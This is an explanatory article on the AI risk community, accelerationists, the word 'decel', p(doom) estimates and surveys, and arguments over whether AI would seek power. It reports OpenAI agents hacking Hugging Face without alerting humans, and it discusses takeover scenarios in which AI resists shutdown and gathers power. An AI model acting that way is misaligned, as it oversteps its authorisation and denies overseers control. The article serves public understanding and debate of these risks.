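# "Decels" and estimates of AI catastrophe: how the AI risk community divides over slowing down

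## Who are the "decels", and what is the AI risk community?

A "decel", short for "decelerationist", is someone who wants to slow down the development of artificial intelligence. The word is mostly an insult, used by people who want AI to advance faster. They aim it at a fairly small community of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who take seriously the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Members of this AI risk community disagree about how probable such a catastrophe is, with estimates from under 1% to over 99%, and about what to do. Some want to halt the most advanced work, some would pause or slow it, and some are building the systems themselves and would continue carefully. Using one word for both the forecast and the policy makes it easy to miss that two people who give the same probability can want opposite policies.

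### Origins of the community

The oldest organisation in the AI risk community at first favoured building AI faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of twenty, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" was the moment when machines smarter than people would begin to design machines smarter still. Yudkowsky wanted to reach it as soon as possible because he expected a mind far smarter than any human to see what was right and act on it. Within a few years he had dropped that belief. He now argued that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that a very skilled machine could have goals with no place in them for people. The institute turned to the problem of making AI safe before anyone made it powerful, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

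In 2009, Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason well. Its regulars, who call themselves rationalists, try to attach probabilities to their beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in. That habit is one reason people in these circles ask each other for a percentage chance of catastrophe, where others might ask only whether someone is worried.

Effective altruism began with the question of where a given sum of money or a working life does the most good. McQue (2026) explains in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, that the movement concentrated at first on global poverty and that many of its members later turned to AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Many were moved by the argument that if people not yet born count as much as people alive now, and if there could be vastly more of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction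 outweighs most other good works. Effective altruists also brought money. Holden Karnofsky founded what is now Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI and biosecurity among other causes. The community has always had close ties to the industry it worries about. Karnofsky, for example, now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded it with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

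Much of the community's social life takes place in and around Berkeley, California, where rationalists and effective altruists share group houses, and people who argue about AI policy are often friends, housemates or colleagues. Andrew Marantz spent time among them for his March 2024 *New Yorker* report, *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. One of his hosts was Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about when they expect human-level machines and how dangerous they think these will be. Her dinner guests debated whether AI would end the world. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, imagines endless coffee-table debates in Bay Area housing co-ops in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, and objects that people who reduce moral choices to calculations can justify almost anything.

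### The worry in outline

Four terms recur in these debates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do any cognitive task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Neither definition requires consciousness, although critics sometimes assume it, as White does when she describes AGI as a "truly sentient" being. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. McQue defines it more broadly, as making systems reflect human values. A system that obeyed its owner perfectly but harmed everyone else could meet the first definition and fail the second. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control.

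The basic worry is that people could lose control of a highly capable AI system. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot tell from the result what it will aim at in situations the training did not cover. If a system became far more capable than people and had a different aim from the one its developers intended, it would have reason to gather money, computers and influence and to stop people from switching it off, because doing so would help it reach almost any aim. People might then be unable to correct the mistake. Some members of the community worry at least as much that someone could use an obedient system to build a biological weapon or seize power.

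In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its AI agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, without alerting any human. The incident is relevant to the claim that capable systems can do things nobody authorised, but much less relevant to whether people would lose the power to correct a system far more capable than these.

### Effective accelerationism and d/acc

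The community's loudest opponents found each other on Twitter in 2022. In May of that year, a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", usually shortened to "e/acc", as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism. Jezos said in a March 2023 audio discussion that he and his friends had begun by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and had bonded over it, according to the transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). In December 2023, *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer with an AI hardware start-up, according to Mother Jones. By then the movement was also meeting in person. In November 2023, hundreds of AI enthusiasts packed a three-storey San Francisco nightclub, with a set by the musician Grimes and a large banner with a call to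 accelerate, Roose reported in *The Automation Race*.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the movement's theory on physics. They claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy. On their account, life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster form of the same process, and a market economy is a form of intelligence because it steers resources to whatever makes civilisation grow. They also borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They argue that regulation reduces variety, and that no central authority can model a chaotic society well enough to steer it. They conclude that people should leave the process alone or, better, speed it up.

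A reader can accept the physics and still reject the conclusion, because the universe's tendency towards an outcome does not make that outcome good. One commenter under the original post compared the argument to a doctor refusing to treat a cancer patient because the patient's nutrients ought to return to the soil. Fisher's theorem also does not establish whether the fittest things left at the end would include people. Jezos and bayeslord are relaxed about this. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms in order to spread to the stars. On this view, some of what the AI risk community counts as a catastrophe would be an evolutionary step. The two camps therefore disagree here about what is worth preserving as well as about what will happen.

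Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large stakes in technology companies, took e/acc to a much bigger audience. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 rests on a simpler argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics: AI will save lives, so anyone who delays it lets people die, which Andreessen likens to murder. Delay would mean more deaths if AI does speed up medicine, but the argument leaves out that a delay would also save lives if it made a catastrophe less likely. White suspects both camps of self-interest. She notes in Citation Needed that Silicon Valley's philosophies tend to recommend whatever makes their followers rich, and that effective altruists mostly push to develop AI despite their talk of danger.

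Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle position in November 2023 under the name "d/acc". The "d" stands chiefly for "defensive", and also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin shares the accelerationists' liking for technology and their distrust of central control. He wants people to choose which technologies to speed up instead of setting one speed for everything. He favours those that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He worries about superintelligent AI as a special case, because it could leave humans no longer in charge.

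### The word "decel"

The accelerationists' founding notes of 2022 attack "proponents of deceleration" and "AGI alarmists" but do not use the word "decel". The word was in use by the autumn of 2023. A Studio Dirt essay on the labels people adopted on Twitter lists "decels" next to "safetycels". In December, Kevin Roose wrote in the *New York Times* that accelerationists shared a scorn for "decels" and "doomers", in a passage that New Savanna (2023) quotes.

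The "-cel" ending is probably part of the insult. "Incel", short for "involuntary celibate", refers to an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Internet users turned its last syllable into a mocking suffix, as in "wordcel" for someone good with words, an example in Wiktionary's *-cel*. The entry *decel* on legost.in, which is built on Wiktionary data, lists "incel" as either an influence on "decel" or half of a blend. Volunteers write these entries, so they are weak evidence of what anyone intended. The word "safetycel" makes the pun more plausible, since abbreviation can't explain its ending.

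Hardly anyone in the sources that trace the word "decel" uses it for themselves. In Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, from October 2023, the economics writer Noah Smith calls it derogatory slang and concedes that most of the people he has in mind would not describe themselves that way. He also applies it well beyond AI, to opponents of Covid vaccines and of solar power. That wider sense fits the AI risk community badly. One reader replied that he agreed with Smith about most kinds of technological progress but that AI was different, and another, in the comments at Noahpinion (2023), pointed out that leading AI scientists and company heads had themselves warned of the worst cases. The blog post *e/acc towards what?* reports that accelerationists call people like its author "decels". The author denies wanting less acceleration and says the question is what to accelerate towards.

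Cambridge Dictionary's *New words*, a blog post from July 2024, defines a decel as someone who believes both that AI and other technologies are developing fast enough to make very serious problems likely and that progress should be deliberately slowed. This combines a forecast with a policy, and so excludes the many people who accept only one of them. Even the example printed below it, from the news site *TechCrunch*, doesn't fit this definition neatly, since the decels it describes still favour building new AI and only want more care. Marantz also combines the forecast and the policy in the *New Yorker* when he uses "decelerationist" for AI pessimists in general. A pessimist may oppose a slowdown because they think it would fail or would hand the lead to someone more reckless.

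### The wider field, and a map

The quarrel between the AI risk community and e/acc is only part of the public debate. McQue, writing in September 2026, groups the effective accelerationists with a "tech right" that wants American dominance over China and little regulation. She contrasts them with a populist right that fears for jobs, children and religious values. Her other groups are "safetyists", such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of extinction; effective altruists; an AI ethics camp that wants attention on present harms such as biased software and mass surveillance; and those who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology.

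Her distinction between safetyists and effective altruists is the weakest part of the scheme. She describes the altruists as the funders and the safetyists as the researchers and campaigners, but then names Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, as a leading effective altruist. The two groups overlap, and both belong to the AI risk community as described here. The guide is more useful on how varied support for slowing down has become. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, shared a platform with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow the pace, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI.

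These people are better grouped by how likely they think a catastrophe is and how fast they think AI should advance than by faction names. Combining the two criteria gives four broad positions.

| | Slow down or stop | Continue or speed up |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe a substantial risk** | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Elon Musk, by his conduct |
| **Catastrophe unlikely** | Timnit Gebru | Marc Andreessen |

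Yudkowsky and Andreessen each favor a policy that matches their forecast. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* notes that Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He wants AI development halted. Andreessen thinks such fears are overblown and wants no limits on development. Using a single word for both the forecast and the policy would do little harm if everyone held one of these two positions.

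Musk has for years estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI turns out badly, yet he founded the AI company xAI, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. He belongs in the upper right because of what he has built, although in September 2026 he endorsed Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, fits her corner only loosely, because she rejects the terms of the first question. When a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, she and her co-authors dismissed its "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. They still objected to the race to build ever larger systems, and called for regulation to protect workers and the public from the companies in that race. Her case for restraint therefore doesn't depend on any risk of extinction.

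The map is crude. The left-hand column groups a permanent ban with a modest slowdown, and Buterin's selective approach does not fit neatly anywhere on it. People also change their positions. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was describing the coming advances as gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said that it might be time to slow down.

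## What does p(doom) measure, and what numbers do people give?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The "p" comes from probability notation, where p(rain) is the chance of rain. This number determines whether someone belongs in the upper or lower half of the map above. But people often have different events in mind when they give a p(doom), so someone who says 10% can be more pessimistic than someone who says 25%.

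### History of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term p(doom), in a LessWrong comment of May 2009. For more than a decade, rationalists and AI researchers used it as shorthand and something of a dark joke. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. In Berkeley, "What's your p(doom)?" became a conversation starter at parties. Kevin Roose introduced the term to readers of the *New York Times* that December as a grim new metric, and in 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

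### What one number can hide

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, published several probabilities in April 2023 because people had misread figures he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people. He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years at 46%, made up of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. Any of the three totals could be called his p(doom), and lists of p(doom) estimates usually show the 46% rounded up to 50%.

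People who expect the same future can seem to disagree about p(doom) because some count only extinction and others count any loss of human control. A reader's comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against the term, gives an example. Alice says 90% because she counts any future in which humans lose power, while Bob says 5% because he counts only futures in which everyone dies. Both expect humans to lose power and probably survive, but Alice concludes that Bob is an optimist. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can also give the same figure when one expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. Preventing these two outcomes would probably take different work.

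Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article that quotes him, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), changes this to "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the odds of doom "above 95 percent", as Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. In a 2026 interview, he put the chance of extinction in less than ten years at over 50%, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. The two figures are consistent if he thinks the catastrophe may well take longer than ten years to arrive.

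Some people estimate p(doom) on the assumption that superintelligence arrives, while others include the chance that it doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% if someone builds superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build it soon could agree with Irving and still give a much lower p(doom).

Estimates also differ in whether they allow for people trying to prevent the disaster. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, allowing for such efforts, and said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies would do some of the necessary work just to sell a good product. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone unless governments act may therefore agree about the technology with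 someone who gives a lower estimate because they expect governments to act.

It can also be unclear whether someone's estimate takes other people's opinions into account. In June 2024 Hinton said that his own reasoning led him to a probability above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20% after giving weight to the opinions of others who were less worried. The lower number is probably the better one to act on, because other informed people may have noticed something he missed. It is less useful to someone collecting expert opinions, because if every expert moves towards the average before answering, the answers will cluster and look like independent agreement.

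### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much of a p(doom) can come from a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose that superintelligence is the only route to catastrophe worth counting. Then:

P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given superintelligence by then)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree that superintelligence, if it comes, has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that it comes by 2036, so her p(doom) for that date is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. Ben thinks there is only an 8% chance that it comes by then, so his is 2%. A newspaper would call Ana a pessimist and Ben an optimist, although they agree about how dangerous the technology is. If Ben thinks there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and still puts the danger at 25%, his p(doom) for the century is also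 20%.

Carla gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and an 80% chance that it would be catastrophic if it arrives. Her overall estimate is 20%, the same as Ana's, but she thinks a catastrophe is more than three times as likely once superintelligence exists. News that AI progress was speeding up would raise Carla's overall estimate sharply but barely change Ana's, because Ana already expects superintelligence soon.

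In a discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter describes people who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI but expect AGI to be hard to align when it comes. Such people can give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. In July 2023, Bengio estimated his p(doom) at about 20% and gave part of his calculation. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI systems or their human users would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. Those two figures multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else.

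The formula leaves out, for example, the risk that weaker AI systems could help someone start a deadly pandemic. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has to add a term for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has broken the calculation into more steps.

### Estimates from individuals

The figures below run from high to low. They cover different events and periods, so the order is not a ranking of how worried people are.

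| Person | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | c. 2025 | 99.5% | Doom, with no date |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | c. 2025 | above 95% | Doom, with no date |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 70–80% | p(doom), not broken down |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | 2026 | over 50% | Human extinction in less than ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | about 50% | Human extinction, if someone builds superintelligence |
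| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI, allowing for countermeasures |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | "Things go really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | June 2024 | 10–20% | All-things-considered p(doom); over 50% on his own reasoning |
| Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum | August 2025 | 12% | p(doom); at least 9% for extinction by 2050 |
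| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | at least 10% | Human extinction, with no date |
| "15", pseudonymous founder of 15.ai | September 2026 | under 1% | Human extinction by 2100, allowing for human intervention |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
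| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | June 2024 | 0% | p(doom), not broken down |

Soares and Hubinger come closest to answering the same question. Soares told Scripps News that he means it literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Their figures are still hard to compare because both are minimums, and someone who says "over 10%" might think the chance is 60%. Hinton has also put the chance of AI killing everyone in the coming decade at around 10%, though Mint reports this second-hand from the BBC.

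Buterin and Christiano differ mainly about what a catastrophe would be like. Buterin's p(doom) is 12%, about a quarter of Christiano's 46%. But extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's total, whereas the death of most humans makes up less than half of Christiano's. Christiano is much more worried than Buterin about a future in which people survive but have made a permanent mistake. The comparison is rough because their deadlines differ.

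These people are not a random sample. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit group that warns about AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that the series' makers admit they approached people through their own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to accept. Nanda called his own 10% absurdly high, meaning it was an absurd risk for humanity to be running. Christiano warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days without having learned anything new.

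### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection. The best known come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group. In autumn 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the previous year, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 took part, or 15%.

Every participant answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Each then received, at random, one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

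| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Probability that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Probability that the long-run effect of such AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

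The median is the middle answer, so half of those who answered the 100-year question said 5% or less. The mean is much higher because a minority gave answers as high as 50% or 90%, while nobody can answer below zero. For example, five invented answers of 1, 2, 5, 15 and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.6%, which is close to the real result. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean takes more account of the minority who are very worried. A government that gave every expert's opinion equal weight would use the mean.

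The wording affected the answers in ways that logic can't explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question, about loss of control, gave higher answers, probably because it put a specific danger in their minds. The general question produced the lowest mean, even though participants were told to assume that the technology exists, which should raise the probability of disaster. They also had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them that things could go well.

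Another study, which Grace and colleagues cite against their own results, found a far larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of the risk almost a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Perhaps people who write "5%" only mean "very unlikely", but Grace doubts this in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. She argues that someone thinking of one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many participants gave answers well above 5%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that the median stands for one in a million, but they don't make it precise.

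Another worry is that frightened researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts paid participants, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among participants who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers did not produce the result. But this also makes the survey a weaker guide to the risk itself, because many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. The survey is much better evidence that concern is common among AI researchers than that the true probability is about 5%.

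Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction, since the questions combine it with permanent disempowerment. Some participants' written comments suggest that they had other disasters in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from present harms. That complaint is about priorities, and it could be right even if the survey measured opinion perfectly.

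AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to SMARTmania, the median estimate for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, with 1,489 answers and a response rate of about a tenth. The answers were lopsided, as before. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter gave answers from 25% to 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

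Survey results from different years can be compared fairly only when the questions are identical. The 2023 survey already had a median of 10% on the question about losing control, so the results don't establish that the typical researcher's estimate doubled in a year. The new figures were also nearly two years old when they appeared, and don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

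### Surveys of people closer to the subject

People who work on AI risk give higher numbers than AI researchers in general. Rob Bensinger surveyed safety researchers in 2021 and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. One commenter considered whether people might give higher estimates in anonymous surveys than in public because they are more candid, but noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions got notably lower answers than Bensinger's. Anonymity alone therefore can't explain his results, and who was asked probably matters more.

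A newer survey fits that pattern. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. They may know more about the subject than the average AI researcher, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

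*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard University a version of the AI Impacts question, and their estimates were higher than those in the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The new version added the word "unimpeded", which encourages people to disregard any attempt to prevent the disaster, and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The paper lists both changes among the likely reasons for the gap, along with the kind of person who attends such an event and more than two years of progress in AI. How much each contributed is unknown.

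### Criticism of the term

King wants people who worry about AI to stop saying "p(doom)". The term is ambiguous, and he thinks it also persuades nobody. Explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, and so does the claim that AI might kill everyone, so listeners who hear both together reject both. Effective accelerationists often dismiss the number as made up. King would have campaigners simply tell the public that AI is risky, and use percentages only with people who are used to them. A reader objected that this invites the reply that every technology is risky and we are still here, which is hard to answer without saying how large the risk is.

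King also says that asking for someone's p(doom) is a badge of membership, and that a high answer can earn approval, which gives people a reason to inflate their estimates. His evidence is thin. It includes a Twitter joke he remembers but couldn't find again, that too low a p(doom) could now get a person turned away from the effective altruists' cuddle pile. Published figures from respected members of the community range from about 10% to over 95%, which is evidence against strong pressure to conform. The pressure to have a number at all may be stronger. At the dinner described in the *New Yorker*, most of Grace's guests were reluctant to commit to a number, and Grace would only narrow hers to between 10 and 90%.

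One commenter under King's essay argued that p(doom) guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so almost any p(doom) is compatible with almost any real risk. Another replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower (1 to 90) mean a chance of about 1%, and odds ten times higher (10 to 9) mean about 53%. That range is still very wide, but it excludes both near-certain disaster and a risk small enough to ignore, which is roughly what Grace was saying. She added that even 10% would be unacceptably high.

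Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News that predictions of doom are not scientific claims because evidence could not disprove them. She is right that no single outcome could refute Hubinger's figure. He thought humanity might well be alive in 2036, so its survival would not prove him wrong. One dry day doesn't refute a 10% forecast of rain either, but weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days for which they forecast 10%. Nobody can do that with extinction. The best available substitute is to test forecasters on nearer events, as forecasting tournaments do.

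Defenders of the number say that the alternatives are worse, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as "p(doom) = 50%". Critics answer that the plain sentence doesn't give a false impression of precision. In a discussion titled *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant accepts that the term doesn't distinguish between takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable, but argues that anyone working to prevent a takeover needs rough probabilities for it. The participant avoids the word "doom" and estimates the risk separately for different situations, such as one in which a leading company is three years ahead of its rivals.

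Heads of AI companies have described the risk without giving numbers, which leaves its size unclear. Sam Altman has called it big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has called it "definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible" (quoted by Konstantinou). Both statements would be true whether the probability was 1% or 60%. Christiano also gave no number in September 2026, when he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was clearly alarmed, but his statement doesn't show whether he thinks a takeover is more likely than the 22% he gave in 2023.

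## Why do people who know the same arguments reach 1% and 95%?

Differences in wording explain only part of the spread in p(doom). Nate Soares puts the chance of human extinction above 95%. Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put it at about 1%. All of them know the standard arguments, but they disagree about whether the events leading to a catastrophe would happen.

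Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists those events and estimates the probability of each. He was then working for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

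| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
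| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. The figure leaves out other AI catastrophes, such as a dictator using an obedient system to seize power. Carlsmith calls it highly unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate steps.

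Yudkowsky and Soares defend a far higher figure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book for general readers. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. As a review in Lawfare notes, they spend little time on when someone might build it, so their claim takes Carlsmith's first step for granted. Granting this step would raise his 5% only to about 8%, so nearly all of the disagreement concerns what happens once people can build such systems.

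The physicist Max Tegmark called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. Marcus, who reports both reactions in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, thinks the truth lies in between. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, complains that much of the criticism conflates three separate claims, including that the book's arguments are sound and that its title is true. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so what matters here is how good the arguments are at each disputed step.

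### Would a capable system seek power whatever its goal?

Pessimists start from the idea that power helps with almost any aim. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking separates AI from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would be working against the people who wanted to stop it.

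Optimists reply that the argument applies only to systems with far-reaching goals. A system that aimed only to finish a translation by noon would gain nothing from having power after noon. In a 2022 list of counterarguments, Katja Grace pointed out that people use "goal-directed" for very different things. Companies want software that gets jobs done, and it could do that with a loose set of useful habits, without pushing the world towards any one outcome. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance and reviewed Carlsmith's report, doubted Carlsmith's version of the convergence hypothesis. He thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Another reviewer, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, observed that humans aren't especially power-seeking either.

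In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give an example of a system that searches hard for a high score without becoming dangerous in this way. A hospital's software generates many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. If it searched through vastly more plans, it would probably find one that the estimator wrongly rated as safe, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Nothing would lead the search to blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the estimator learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give blackmail an especially good score. The software would still fail badly, because the patient would go untreated, but nobody would have lost control of it.

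Pessimists answer that AI companies are trying to build a different kind of system from the hospital software. A customer who wants an AI to run a research project for months needs it to find ways past obstacles, and people who object are one kind of obstacle. Pessimists add that the system doesn't need desires in the human sense to act this way, just as a chess program counters every attempt to beat it without having feelings about winning. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things.

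The chess example shows that a program can pursue an aim relentlessly without feelings, but that aim is limited to the game. Even a system with broad, lasting aims might have other aims that restrain it. Most people want money and don't rob banks, including some who could get away with it, because they also care about not being thieves. An incentive to seek power leads to a takeover only if nothing else in the system outweighs it, and that depends on what the system learned in training.

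### Does training produce the intended goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for behaviour and leaves the aims behind it largely to chance. They compare it to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but did not make leaving descendants what people care about above all. People enjoy sex and sweet food, and they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, an AI system could acquire aims that lead to good scores in training but to different behaviour once it has more options.

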